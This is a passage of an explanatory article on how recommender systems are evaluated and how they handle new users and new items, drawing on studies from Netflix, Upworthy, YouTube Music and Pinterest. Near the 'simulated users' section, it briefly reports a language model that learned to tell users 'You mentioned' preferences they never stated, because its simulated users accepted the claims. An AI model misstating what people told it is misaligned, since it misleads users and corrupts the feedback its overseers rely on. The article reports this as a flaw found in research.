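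Self-normalisation and the best β differ when propensities vary between users. Suppose the app shows B to half of its users with probability 0.5, and 10% of them click. It shows B to the other half with probability 0.05, and 30% of them click. For always showing B, the variance per exposure is 3.06 with plain weighting, 2.30 with self-normalisation and 2.22 with the best β. Using either remedy therefore matters more here than which one is used. Jeunen and Gupta recommend the best β once a modest amount of data is available, and describe self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples.

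Noise is a much greater problem when the app recommends a whole list. An app can fill ten ordered places from 100 items in more than 60 billion billion ways, so the old system has almost never shown the exact list the new one would choose. Evaluators therefore assume something about how people read lists, for example that a click on an item doesn't depend on the items around it. Even then, a few weights can dominate the estimate. In one simulation of long rankings in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), self-normalisation raised the squared bias of a weighted estimate from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its variance from 313.7 to 6.5.

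### Combining a click model with the weights

A team could skip the weights and use a model that predicts clicks, averaging its predictions for the items that the new policy would show. This direct method has little noise, but its accuracy depends on the model's. Strehl and colleagues explain that the model may be poor for items that rarely appear in the log, which may be the ones the new policy would show. If a log contains a million exposures of A and a hundred of B, training will give up accuracy on B to improve accuracy on A.

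The doubly robust estimate, which Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied to this problem, starts from the model's predictions and uses the log to correct them. Write m(a, x) for the model's predicted click probability and b for the item that the new policy would choose. Then

V = (1/n) Σ [m(b, x) + (r − m(a, x)) · 1(a = b) / p(a|x)]

where 1(a = b) is 1 if the log shows the new policy's choice and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts a 15% click rate for B. The 20 clicks each exceed this prediction by 0.85, and the 80 exposures without a click each fall short of it by 0.15. The correction is (20 × 0.85 − 80 × 0.15) / 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.05, which brings the estimate back to 0.20.

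The table shows what happens to the estimate for B, whose true click rate is taken to be 0.20, if somebody also records the propensity wrongly as 0.2:

| Method | Correct propensity | Wrong propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, model predicts 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

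The doubly robust estimate is right if either the model or the propensity is right. If both are wrong, its bias is the product of the model's error and the relative error in the weight, here −0.05 × 0.5 = −0.025. Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets where they knew the correct answer and the exact propensities. The direct method had a much larger bias than the others, and the doubly robust estimate varied less than plain weighting.

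The doubly robust formula still depends on overlap. If the app never showed B, the correction is zero and the formula returns the model's prediction unchanged. The result then contains no evidence about B, even though it looks like an estimate from data.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

A recommendation can attract many clicks from people who would have visited the same page without it. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, imagine a shopper who is looking at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Someone shopping for winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway. They call such a click a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click, which leads to a page the person would not otherwise have visited.

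The researchers had no access to Amazon's systems, so they used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar. They looked for days when visits to one product jumped to at least five times the usual number while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. An author's television appearance, for instance, can bring many people to the page for a new book. If interest in the recommended products hasn't changed, any extra clicks on them must come from people seeing the recommendations.

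Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations, and a sudden rush brings 1,000 more visits and 30 more clicks. The causal click rate is 30 / 1,000 = 3%. At that rate, the recommendations would cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, or 25%. Sharma and colleagues found about the same proportions across more than 4,000 products and concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. Recommendations accounted for roughly 30% of page views on the site, so by this estimate they caused about 8% of page views.

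That figure is close to the result of a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by 5–9%. But the method depends on the crowd behaving like ordinary visitors. People who arrive for one book may be less inclined to browse, which would make the causal share look too small. The sample also included unusually many ebooks. The study covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which weren't personalised, so it is a poor guide to what a modern video feed adds.

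*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement on Netflix would fall if a simpler recommender replaced the current one. The loss would be 4% with matrix factorisation, an older method of finding patterns in who chose what, and 12% with a ranking by popularity. Most of the extra viewing came from matching titles to the right people, not from exposure alone, and moderately popular titles gained most. The study treats differences in exposure as random after accounting for recorded characteristics, so an unrecorded reason for showing someone a title could bias these figures.

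### How Netflix measures what an item adds

Netflix now makes such estimates for individual items from randomised logs. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) ask how much value the service would lose if it removed an item and the recommender showed its next-best choice. Suppose a film is the top pick on 10% of visits and 20% of those viewers click it, while 18% would have clicked the second pick. The film gets 2 clicks per 100 visits but adds only 0.2, because the second pick would have got 1.8.

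To estimate an item's incremental value, Netflix simulates a "leave-one-out" policy that shows the recommender's top pick unless that pick is the removed item, in which case it shows the second. The exploration log includes some visits where the app happened to make each of these choices, along with the probability of each choice (its propensity). The incremental value is the self-normalised estimate with the item minus the estimate without it. Netflix repeats the calculation for each position on the page and combines the results.

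A recommender with several stages is harder to simulate, because removing an item early changes what every later stage receives. For these systems, Guo and colleagues multiply two quantities:

incremental value = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is the number of clicks an item adds per session when it is a candidate, and universality is the share of sessions in which it is a candidate. A documentary that adds 0.05 clicks per session when it is a candidate, but is one in only 2% of sessions, has the same incremental value as a comedy that adds 0.002 and is a candidate in half of them. Raw click counts would not show how much the documentary matters to the few people who could see it.

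An item's irreplaceability is measured by comparing sessions that included it with sessions that didn't, each weighted by its propensity. When the system fills a list one place at a time, an item has several chances to appear. If an item that hasn't yet been chosen has a 10% chance at each of three places, its overall propensity is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Netflix compared these estimates with A/B tests that removed rows of titles from its homepage. Across 11 tests, the estimated and measured losses had an R² of 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect fit. This is good evidence for using the method to decide which rows deserve attention, though 11 tests is a small number. The company also requires at least 100 observations per row, so a row that has hardly appeared gets no estimate. It keeps propensities between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which means a single session can still be weighted 10,000 times.

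### Testing language models against real clicks

A cheaper option is to ask a language model which item people will click. Jung and An (2026) tested this in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, using headline experiments that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In each experiment, the site randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. This removes most of the problems with ordinary click logs, because neither the article nor a recommender's choice of audience can explain why one headline got more clicks.

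Jung and An took an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, and trained a copy on the clicks from earlier experiments. The test used 2,892 pairs of headlines from later experiments, and the task was to pick the one with more clicks:

| Method | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Simple text classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% |
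| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Training on clicks mattered more than size, since the smallest Qwen3 model trained on them beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. When Jung and An gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the ten most similar solved pairs with each question, its score rose from 62.8% to 71.2%, still below the simple text classifier. The prompted models did worse partly because they misjudged what attracts clicks. Headlines with question marks tended to lose, but Qwen3-8B without click training favoured them, and Opus 5.5 underestimated the penalty.

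The test pairs had clearly different click rates, which made the task easier. When the trained model had to pick the best of all the headlines in an experiment (about four on average), it succeeded 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for random guessing.

Its advantage disappeared on news clicks from MSN, where a recommender had chosen the articles each reader saw. The model had to identify which article on a short list the reader had clicked, and random guessing would be right about 22% of the time. With the reader's past clicks as input, the trained model scored 38.1% and a prompted Sonnet 5.5 scored 38.6%. Which article someone clicks depends heavily on who they are, and both models scored about nine points higher with the reader's history than without it. Clicks in the MSN log also reflect both an article's appeal and the recommender's decisions about where and to whom to show it,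 so a model trained on them may partly learn those decisions.

Watch time was even harder to predict. Jung and An paired randomly inserted videos from KuaiRand. The same person saw both videos in a pair on the same day, and the videos were similar in length, but the person watched only one of them for a long time. The trained model picked that one in 56.2% of 3,000 pairs, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On 1,000 of those pairs it scored 55.9%, against 53.5% for Sonnet 5.5, a difference that could be chance. The models read only captions, which leave out most of what makes a video worth watching. Random exposure can't explain the poor scores. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's score to 59.4% but hardly changed the trained model's, so the trained model had also not learned to use that history.

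### Why a predicted click is still not a preference

The headline experiments show how much click rates can vary for the same article. In one pair, for an article on Batman's mental health, 1.20% of readers clicked one headline, more than four times the 0.27% who clicked the other. Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, the wording must have caused most of that difference, but clicks don't measure whether the additional readers were glad they came. Jung and An state that their model predicts clicks and not benefit to readers, and that someone could use it to write better clickbait.

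Their study also didn't survey any readers. The 53.7% comes from a language model's answers to a question, so the gap between 53.7% and 86.5% doesn't measure how far people's wishes differ from their clicks.

The weighting methods work equally well if r is a survey answer instead of a click, so a team could use them to estimate satisfaction under a new policy, but survey answers are scarce. At the response rate of Kuaishou's satisfaction survey, about one answer per 10,000 views, KuaiRand's 1.19 million random exposures would have produced about 119 answers, spread over 7,583 videos. A company that wants to compare policies by satisfaction would have to survey users far more often about random recommendations than about the rest of the feed.

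## Recommending to people the system does not know

Someone who has just installed an app has no history, unlike the new users for whom OneRec's recall fell by a quarter. The app has to choose what to show on the first screen, whether to ask questions, and how much to infer from people who seem similar. It then has to determine how much weight to give the first few clicks.

### What to show first

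The simplest first screen shows the most popular items. Many people will like some of them, but their clicks reveal little about individual taste. Suppose an app knows from earlier users that half of people are thriller fans and half prefer musicals. It can open with a hit comedy that both groups like or a dark thriller that divides them:

| | Hit comedy | Dark thriller |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, thriller fans | 42% | 60% |
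| Click rate, musical fans | 40% | 5% |
| Average click rate | 41% | 32.5% |
| Chance that the newcomer is a thriller fan, after a click | 51.2% | 92.3% |
| The same chance, after no click | 49.2% | 29.6% |

The last two rows come from Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that the newcomer is a thriller fan:

new odds = old odds × (click rate among thriller fans / click rate among musical fans)

The odds start at 1. A click on the comedy multiplies them by 42/40 = 1.05, which barely changes them. A click on the thriller multiplies them by 60/5 = 12. If the newcomer doesn't click, the multiplier is the ratio of the chances of not clicking, which for the thriller is 40/95, or about 0.42.

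Showing the thriller first gets 8.5 fewer clicks per 100 newcomers than showing the comedy first. On the next screen, the app can offer another thriller to those who clicked and a musical to the rest. If musical fans like musicals as much as thriller fans like thrillers, 47.6% of people will click. If the app opened with the comedy, its best next choice is another comedy, which 41% will click. Starting with the thriller therefore produces more total clicks by the third screen, but only from people who stay that long. Musical fans account for most of the clicks lost at the start, since only 5% of them click the first film they see.

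A page with room for several items can mix popular and distinctive ones, which reduces the trade-off between them. Distinctive items also have to be familiar enough for somebody to click. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) describes older methods that give every newcomer the same list of items to rate, ordered by popularity or by how much people's ratings vary. A decision tree instead picks each item based on the newcomer's previous answers, until it has placed the newcomer in a group with similar tastes.

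Gardete and Santos (2020), in *No data?*, modelled 71,143 visitors to a used-car site, few of whom would buy more than one car. The most profitable policy in their model usually showed different kinds of car first and narrowed the choice later. It could recommend a car that the shopper was unlikely to buy in order to learn from the response. They estimate that this policy would raise profit by 33% over the site's fixed recommendations, but they didn't test it live. Much of the gain came from keeping shoppers on the site, so an informative first screen is a bad choice if it makes them leave.

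### Choosing which questions to ask

A direct question can separate the groups without using up a recommendation. One way to choose questions is by how much uncertainty the answer should remove. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summing over the groups

expected information = H(before the answer) − average H(after the answer)

With two equally likely groups, H is 1 bit. The newcomer's response to the comedy removes 0.0003 bits on average, and their response to the thriller removes 0.28. A question that 90% of thriller fans and 10% of musical fans would answer "yes" to would remove 0.53 bits.

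Information about taste is useful only if it changes what the app shows. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) therefore values a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the recommendation, and lets the system stop asking when the expected improvement is zero. By this measure, opening with the comedy provides no useful information, because the app would show another comedy next whatever the newcomer did.

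*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to how an AI assistant should present its answers, for instance with humour or formal definitions. The system learns from other users which preferences go together, so each answer a user gives also changes its predictions about questions it hasn't asked. With simulated users, five questions closed 80.8% of the gap between a generic response and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Assuming that everyone had average preferences closed about 75.5% of the gap without any questions. Choosing questions at random scored within 0.01 of the best rule on a five-point scale, because most of the benefit came from inferring the answers to the other questions.

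*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that the film site MovieLens showed members 3 million prompts about particular films, and 98.8% went unanswered. Members who hadn't seen a film could say how they expected to rate it. In 551 cases they later rated the film, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with those ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.59 for the best model the researchers trained.

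The members' advantage seemed larger among those whose first recorded rating came in the same month, although the difference could be chance. Those members had typically rated about 100 films already, so the study provides little evidence about somebody's first minute on the site. Members' guesses about other films also did not detectably improve accuracy, so a questionnaire at sign-up may be a poor substitute for asking about the specific item.

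People may be more willing to answer questions when they have just asked for something. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a test in which 12 people typed a request and compared versions of a recommender that asked zero, one or two follow-up questions. Nine ranked the two-question version best, and ten ranked the version with no questions worst.

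### Trying the questions on simulated users

YouTube Music asks new users to scroll through artists and tap the ones they like. Each person signs up only once, so a bad set of questions in a live test can permanently spoil their first impression. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated new users for the service.

The researchers began with real users who had completed an earlier version of this process, and treated each person's most-played artists over the following weeks as their true taste. They trained one neural network to generate realistic sets of favourite artists, and another to predict, from those favourites and the session so far, whether a user would tap the next artist and whether they would stop. They then ran the simulated users through the real service's software on test accounts.

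The first trial tested a policy that favoured artists people were likely to tap. With 200,000 simulated users, it got 1.36% more taps than the existing policy, and after launch the real increase was 1.17%. A live test with about 134,000 people had shown a 0.76% decrease, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −5.05% to 3.04%, so it couldn't show whether taps had risen or fallen.

The simulator also helped to tune a policy that balances how likely people are to tap an artist against how much of the musical range the chosen artists cover. This balance matters because artists whom everybody taps are as uninformative as the hit comedy. The simulator ranked three settings in the same order as a large live test by number of taps, but not by number of artists shown. The differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance, and a random guess would order three settings correctly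 one time in six. More taps don't guarantee better recommendations later.

A simulator trained on responses to old policies can give inaccurate estimates for a very different one. If it overestimates a policy's performance, a live test will reveal the mistake, but some users will get worse recommendations during the test. If it underestimates the performance, the team may discard a good policy and never find out. Simulating more users narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the model, so a result can be precise but wrong. Hsu and colleagues suggest running live tests on some policies that the simulator ranks low.

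Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues trained a language model to question cooperative simulated users, it learned to open with "You mentioned" and then name preferences that the user had never stated. The simulated users accepted these claims, so training never corrected the behavior.

### Learning from earlier groups of users

A newcomer's taste group is uncertain, and the app has to keep recommending while it finds out. Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, address this for services where many people arrive together, using a quiz app at a German university. Their system is a bandit, meaning a method that chooses repeatedly among options and learns only from the results of its own choices. It counts a correct answer as a success, and works as follows:

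1. It uses an earlier cohort's answers to sort the questions into types and the users into groups with similar results. The live version had five types and 23 groups.
2. For each group, it calculates the success rate on each type of question.
3. When a newcomer registers, it uses their faculty to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. It then averages the groups' success rates, weighted by those probabilities.
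4. It chooses ten unseen questions for the day's quiz. It favours types with high estimated success rates but sometimes tries uncertain ones, using a method called Thompson sampling. It also rations types that the user is about to exhaust.
5. When the day ends, it updates the user's estimates with all the answers at once. After a user has answered at least ten questions, it also revises their group probabilities. New answers also adjust the groups' success rates, at 30% of their normal weight.

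The estimated success rate for one type of question is

(10m + s) / (10 + n)

where m is the weighted average from the groups, n is the number of questions of that type the user has answered, and s is the number they got right. The earlier cohort's data thus counts as much as ten of the user's own answers. If m is 53%, one correct answer raises the estimate to 57.3%. If the earlier data counted as only one answer, the estimate would jump to 76.5%. The choice of this number determines how quickly the system trusts a newcomer's first responses.

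In one simulation, people with the same recorded background belonged to one of two hidden types with opposite preferences, in proportions of 65% to 35%. The table shows the average success rates:

| Method | First 5 sessions | All 25 sessions | Minority type, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62.2% | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Permanent assignment to the likeliest group | 59.2% | 60.9% | 50.6% |
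| Estimates based on background alone (Thompson sampling version) | 59.2% | 60.7% | 50.2% |
| No earlier data | 57.6% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Treating people as typical of their background gave a better start than having no earlier data, but it served the minority badly throughout. A team that reviews only the first few sessions could therefore approve this method even though it harms many of its users. The full system used the same background information but let people's own answers override it. Its advantage depended on the new cohort resembling the old one. When the old cohort's preferences were irrelevant to the new one, the users the system served worst did worse than they would have with no earlier data.

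The live test randomly assigned 713 registered participants to this system or to random questions for 25 days. The main result covers only 52 people, from the four largest faculties, who answered at least 30 questions and took part both early and late. Their share of correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points with the system and fell by 1.7 points with random questions (p = 0.043). Among all 96 people who took part both early and late, the difference between the two versions was 3.3 points rather than 6.2, and could be due to chance. The system had no detectable effect on participation. Even a clear improvement in correct answers wouldn't show that people preferred the system's questions, since those questions may have been easier for them.

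Zhu, An and Ji (2026), in *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions*, describe a system that learns about features of items instead of groups of users. It first picks a broad aspect such as genre or mood, then specific tags, then an item, and feedback on the item updates all three levels. They measured how far the tenth recommendation fell short of the best available item. With a neural model, the average shortfall dropped from 0.239 to 0.060 on a film dataset, but only from 0.239 to 0.214 on a music dataset. With a linear model, there was no significant gain on the music data or on Amazon products. The test allowed the system to recommend the same item repeatedly, so finding one good film was enough to score well.

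### Inferring taste from a short description

A language model already knows something about films and the people who watch them, so it can make recommendations without data from earlier users. Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, gave models a short description of each person and 50 items to choose from. Three of the items were ones the person had actually chosen, and a random top ten would include 20% of them. These are the results for films:

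| Method | Given age, gender and occupation | Given one liked film |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 20.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to rank the films | 26.9% | 39.1% |
| Text embeddings (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 24.7% | 46.5% |

Text embeddings turn each description into a list of numbers so that a computer can rank films by similarity. With any of these methods, knowing one film a person liked helped far more than knowing three demographic facts about them. Profiles worked better for job adverts, where the same embedding model used people's education and work history to find 52.1% of the right adverts. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, so a current model might rank items better.

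Kusano and colleagues didn't compare these methods with recommending popular items, but Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii (2026) did so for films in *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems*. A list of ten popular films included something the person liked in 26.8% of cases, compared with 10.1% for text similarity and 0.8% for a small text model that reordered candidates.

The 0.8% isn't a fair measure of language models. The text model had only 22 million parameters, and its 200 candidates included just 10.9% of the films people liked. The candidates for the other methods, including random choice, reportedly included 60.9%. Picking 200 films at random from the catalogue of 49,157 should capture about 0.4% of the liked films, so those methods apparently chose from a much easier set. A fair test would give a popularity ranking and a current language model the same candidates.

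Any advantage language models have may be brief. *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that language models generally predicted Amazon ratings better than trained neural networks for people with up to five past interactions, and worse for people with more. An app could start with a language model and switch to a behavioural model after a few clicks, although the best time to switch will vary between services.

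### How far to trust the first clicks

Some of a newcomer's first clicks may be accidents. Suppose every film in the earlier example has a 10% chance of an accidental tap, whatever the person's taste. The thriller's click rates become 64% among thriller fans and 14.5% among musical fans, so one click raises the probability that the newcomer is a thriller fan to 81.5% instead of 92.3%. A click on a second thriller would raise it to 95.1%. Waiting for that second click before filling the page with thrillers has little downside. The quiz system's ten-answer threshold similarly protects its group probabilities, though even a lucky guess changes the user's own estimates the next day.

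Shared accounts are harder to handle. If a thriller fan and a musical fan use the same account and each clicks one favourite, one click multiplies the odds by 12 and the other divides them by 12. The estimate returns to 50%, and the model recommends the hit comedy, as it would for a new account. More clicks from both of them won't help, because the model treats each account as belonging to a single taste group.

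When several people share an account, separate profiles solve the problem if people use them. Otherwise, the app can keep two sets of estimates for the account and use the time, the device and the first click of each visit to choose between them. A single musical in a history of thrillers could be an accidental tap, but musicals every Saturday morning suggest a second person.

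## Recommending items nobody has clicked yet

An app can ask new users what they like. But until people have seen a new video, the app can predict who will enjoy it only from its content, who uploaded it and how similar videos have done. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has dealt with this problem since 2024. Pinterest users save images and product pages, called Pins, to themed boards, and the catalogue holds hundreds of billions of Pins.

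### Why models score new items too low

Many ranking models learn an embedding, a list of numbers, for each item from the clicks it receives, so a new item's embedding is untrained. In the Alibaba shopping system described in *GateSID* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 20% of new items had embeddings that were all zeros. Other systems start with random numbers, which act as noise. *From Local Indices to Global Identifiers* (2026) points out that when a model scores a whole list together, this noise also disturbs the scores of the other items. *Let It Go?* (2025) instead starts each embedding from the item's content and lets training change it slightly, which improved recommendations of new items on all three datasets tested.

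Models also use historical features, such as counts of past clicks and saves, which are zero for a new item. A model that sees only the number of saves can't distinguish an item that nobody has seen from one that thousands of people ignored. *Warmer for Less* (Ebrahimi, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) studied Pinterest's Related Pins, the recommendations that appear below a Pin someone has opened. Removing the historical features from the ranking model hurt its predictions far more than removing the others. Among Pins that people engaged with, the model scored those with little history 8–14% lower than established ones.

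That gap doesn't prove that the model was wrong, since an accurate model would also give new Pins lower scores if they were less appealing. Testing the model's accuracy requires comparing predicted and observed engagement rates separately for new and old Pins. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that Pinterest's models tend to predict too little engagement for new Pins and too much for old ones.

Content features can be missing too. Computing an embedding from an image takes time, so the embedding may not be ready when the Pin first becomes available, in which case the model receives a default value. Some of Pinterest's older embeddings depend on which boards a Pin appears on, and a new Pin may be on hardly any.

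### Finding the stage that loses them

An item must pass every stage of the pipeline to reach the screen, so its chance of appearing is the product of the pass rates at each stage. Suppose retrieval passes on 4% of relevant established Pins and 2% of relevant new ones, and the ranker then shows 10% of the established Pins it receives and 5% of the new ones. A relevant established Pin then has a 0.4% chance of appearing, and a relevant new one has a 0.1% chance. If the ranker also showed 10% of the new Pins it received, their chance would rise to 0.2%, still half the chance of an established Pin. If retrieval passed on no new Pins, improving the ranker would not help them appear.

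For each stage, Gudmundsson and colleagues measure what share of the input is new Pins that few people have seen, and how likely such a Pin is to be among the top results that the stage passes on. On Related Pins, retrieval returned new Pins at about the same rate as established ones, but the ranker put most of the new ones below the cutoff, so the team concentrated on ranking.

On Search, the losses began at retrieval. To check whether Pinterest lacked relevant new Pins, the team retrieved far more new Pins than usual for a small sample of searches and scored them with its relevance model. Some were relevant, so the problem lay in retrieval. This kind of check is useful at any stage, because a low survival rate can also mean that the new items are worse.

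### Estimating engagement from a few impressions

Pinterest can't try out every upload, so it first selects a limited set of promising new Pins. A model predicts each Pin's engagement rate from its content and from information outside Pinterest. The system then combines this prediction with the results so far:

estimated rate = (αN + e) / (N + n)

Here α is the predicted rate, e is the number of engagements and n is the number of impressions. N determines how many impressions the prediction counts for. The quiz app's estimate for new users has the same form.

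Suppose the model predicts a rate of 4% and N is 100. If a Pin gets 1 engagement in its first 20 impressions, the raw rate is 5%, but the estimate is (4 + 1) / 120, or about 4.2%. With no engagements, the raw rate would be 0% and the estimate 3.3%. After 50 engagements in 1,000 impressions, the raw rate is still 5%, but the estimate rises to 4.9%.

The system explores the Pins with the highest estimates. Pinterest calls a Pin "under-explored" and keeps it in the exploration set until it has either enough engagements for a reliable record or enough impressions to show that its engagement rate is low.

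This selection depends heavily on the first prediction. If the model underrates a Pin so badly that the system never selects it, e and n stay at zero and the estimate never changes. Pinterest adds its uncertainty bonuses at the ranking stage, so they can't help a Pin that doesn't reach it.

### Helping retrieval find new Pins

Pinterest now keeps under-explored Pins in a separate index for one of its retrieval methods, which matches words. The method takes a certain number of candidates from that index, so established Pins can't crowd out the under-explored ones.

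Another method uses random walks, which step from a Pin to a board that contains it and then to another Pin on that board. Old Pins are on more boards, so the walks reach them more often. Pinterest corrects for this by giving extra weight to steps that lead to under-explored Pins. If a board has nine established Pins and one under-explored Pin to choose from, the under-explored one normally has a 10% chance of being chosen next. Tripling its weight raises the chance to 3/12, or 25%.

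A third method compares an embedding of the request with embeddings of the candidates. Pinterest can train a separate model for new Pins that uses no engagement features, but maintaining two models is expensive, so it developed one for both old and new Pins. On Related Pins, the request includes the Pin the user has opened. If that Pin is popular, its engagement history can lead the model to favor other old Pins. The revised model processes content and engagement separately and combines them only near the end, which preserves more information about the content.

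### Changing what the ranker relies on

Pinterest added embeddings based only on a Pin's content, including one trained to match images with text. Such features have a weakness, though. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Covers and Titles* that editing a new video's cover and title could raise its ranking, and that a model that didn't use them ranked new videos better.

When a Pin's embedding isn't ready, Pinterest fills in each dimension with a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to that dimension's values across the catalogue. Suppose the values in one dimension average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A default of 0 would be eight standard deviations from the average, whereas a random draw will usually fall between 0.6 and 1. Using random draws avoids penalising a Pin for a late embedding. But the draws contain no information about the Pin, and because they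 are independent, together they may not resemble any real embedding.

During training, Pinterest also hides items' engagement features at random, so the model has to learn from content as well. Hiding each feature independently worked better than hiding them all at once, and the resulting models put less weight on engagement and more on content and context. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues randomly hid historical features on Related Pins, a measure of saves among the top three recommendations fell by 1.02% for new Pins in their offline test. They note that it is hard to choose which features to hide, so the technique may not help other teams.

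Hiding features makes the model rely less on engagement for every Pin, including those with a long and useful history. Pinterest therefore feeds the Pin's age, content and engagement into a part of the network that learns from their combinations. The model can then rely on content when a Pin is new and on engagement later. For new Pins, Pinterest also updates the engagement features in near real time instead of once a day.

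### Correcting the scores by content type

Calibration adjusts predictions to match observed rates. As with new users, predictions can be right on average but wrong for one group, and a single adjustment for all items won't correct that. Suppose the model predicts a 2% engagement rate for new Pins whose observed rate is 3.8%. The ranker will put a typical new Pin below an established one with a correctly predicted rate of 3%. Pinterest's calibration model takes the type of content into account, so in this example it would nearly double the scores of new Pins. However, it learns only from the new Pins that were selected to be shown, so the adjustment may not suit the rest.

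Ebrahimi and colleagues reduce the gap during training instead. They add a penalty equal to the squared difference between the average scores of established and new Pins. Among Pins that users clicked to enlarge, the gap fell from 13.65% to 0.53%. But the penalty pushes the two averages together even if new Pins are less appealing, so it could make the model overrate them.

In an A/B test on Related Pins with about 12 million users per group, the penalty raised saves of new Pins by 7.88% without significantly changing total saves. On Search, a strong version made results significantly less relevant, so Gudmundsson and colleagues had to apply it much more cautiously there.

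### Results on Related Pins

Pinterest measured its changes by engagement volume, the total number of positive actions such as clicks and saves that a group of Pins receives. These are the combined gains from its A/B tests on Related Pins:

| Group of changes | All new Pins | Under-explored Pins |
|---|---|---|
| Set of new Pins to explore | +7.75% | +16.92% |
| Random-walk retrieval | +3.91% | +3.71% |
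| Features used in retrieval | +2.48% | +3.97% |
| Features used in ranking | +5.57% | +18.52% |
| Design of the retrieval models | +5.95% | +5.52% |
| Design of the ranking models | +8.63% | +6.57% |

For under-explored Pins, the largest gains came from the dedicated set of Pins and the ranking features. Each row combines several launches, so we can't separate the effects of imputation, hidden features and calibration.

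The rows shouldn't be added up either, because the effects of the changes can overlap. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their score penalty, a direct connection from content features to the final layers, and extra training on blends of examples. Separately, these raised saves of new Pins by 7.88%, 5.98% and 2.45%, which adds up to 16.31%, but together they raised saves by 9.62%.

Engagement volume also rises if the app shows new Pins more often, even if each one is less likely to get a click. Pinterest set strict limits on how much overall engagement could fall in these tests. The figures are good evidence that new Pins received more engagement, but they don't measure how much more accurate the predictions became.

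### Codes that a generative model can't reach

Some recommenders describe items with semantic IDs, short codes computed from their content. An encoder first turns an item's text or images into an embedding. The system finds the closest entry in a list called a codebook and uses that entry's number as the first token of the code. It subtracts the entry from the embedding, codes the remainder with a second codebook, and so on. Zhu and colleagues use four codebooks of 256 entries each, enough for about 4.3 billion codes.

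Real embeddings have many dimensions, but one is enough to show how this works. Suppose two very similar items have the values 7.3 and 7.6:

| | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Closest of 0, 5 and 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Remainder | 2.3 | −2.4 |
| Closest of −2, 0 and 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Remainder | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Closest of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The items are almost identical, but their codes have no token in common. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this sensitivity by rearranging the fields of product descriptions without changing any words. On average, 38.4% of the items received a different code.

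A ranking model can use these codes as extra features and apply what it has learned about existing products to a new one that shares their first tokens. Zhu and colleagues' model relies mainly on those broad tokens when an item has little history and uses the finer ones as that history grows. In a month-long A/B test, it raised the overall click rate by 1.1% and orders by 1.6%.

Recommending new items is harder for a generative recommender, because it must produce an item's whole code one token at a time. *DREAM* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary ranker can give a new item a poor score but still keep it as a candidate, while a generative model may never produce the item's code, in which case the item cannot be recommended.

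The usual generation method, beam search, keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial codes after each token. Discarding a partial code removes every item whose code begins with it. In cases where a separate model ranked the correct item in its top ten, Wang, Li and colleagues found that the generative model TIGER had kept only 29.9% of the correct items after three tokens. They didn't test new items, which would probably be discarded more often because the model hasn't been trained to produce their codes.

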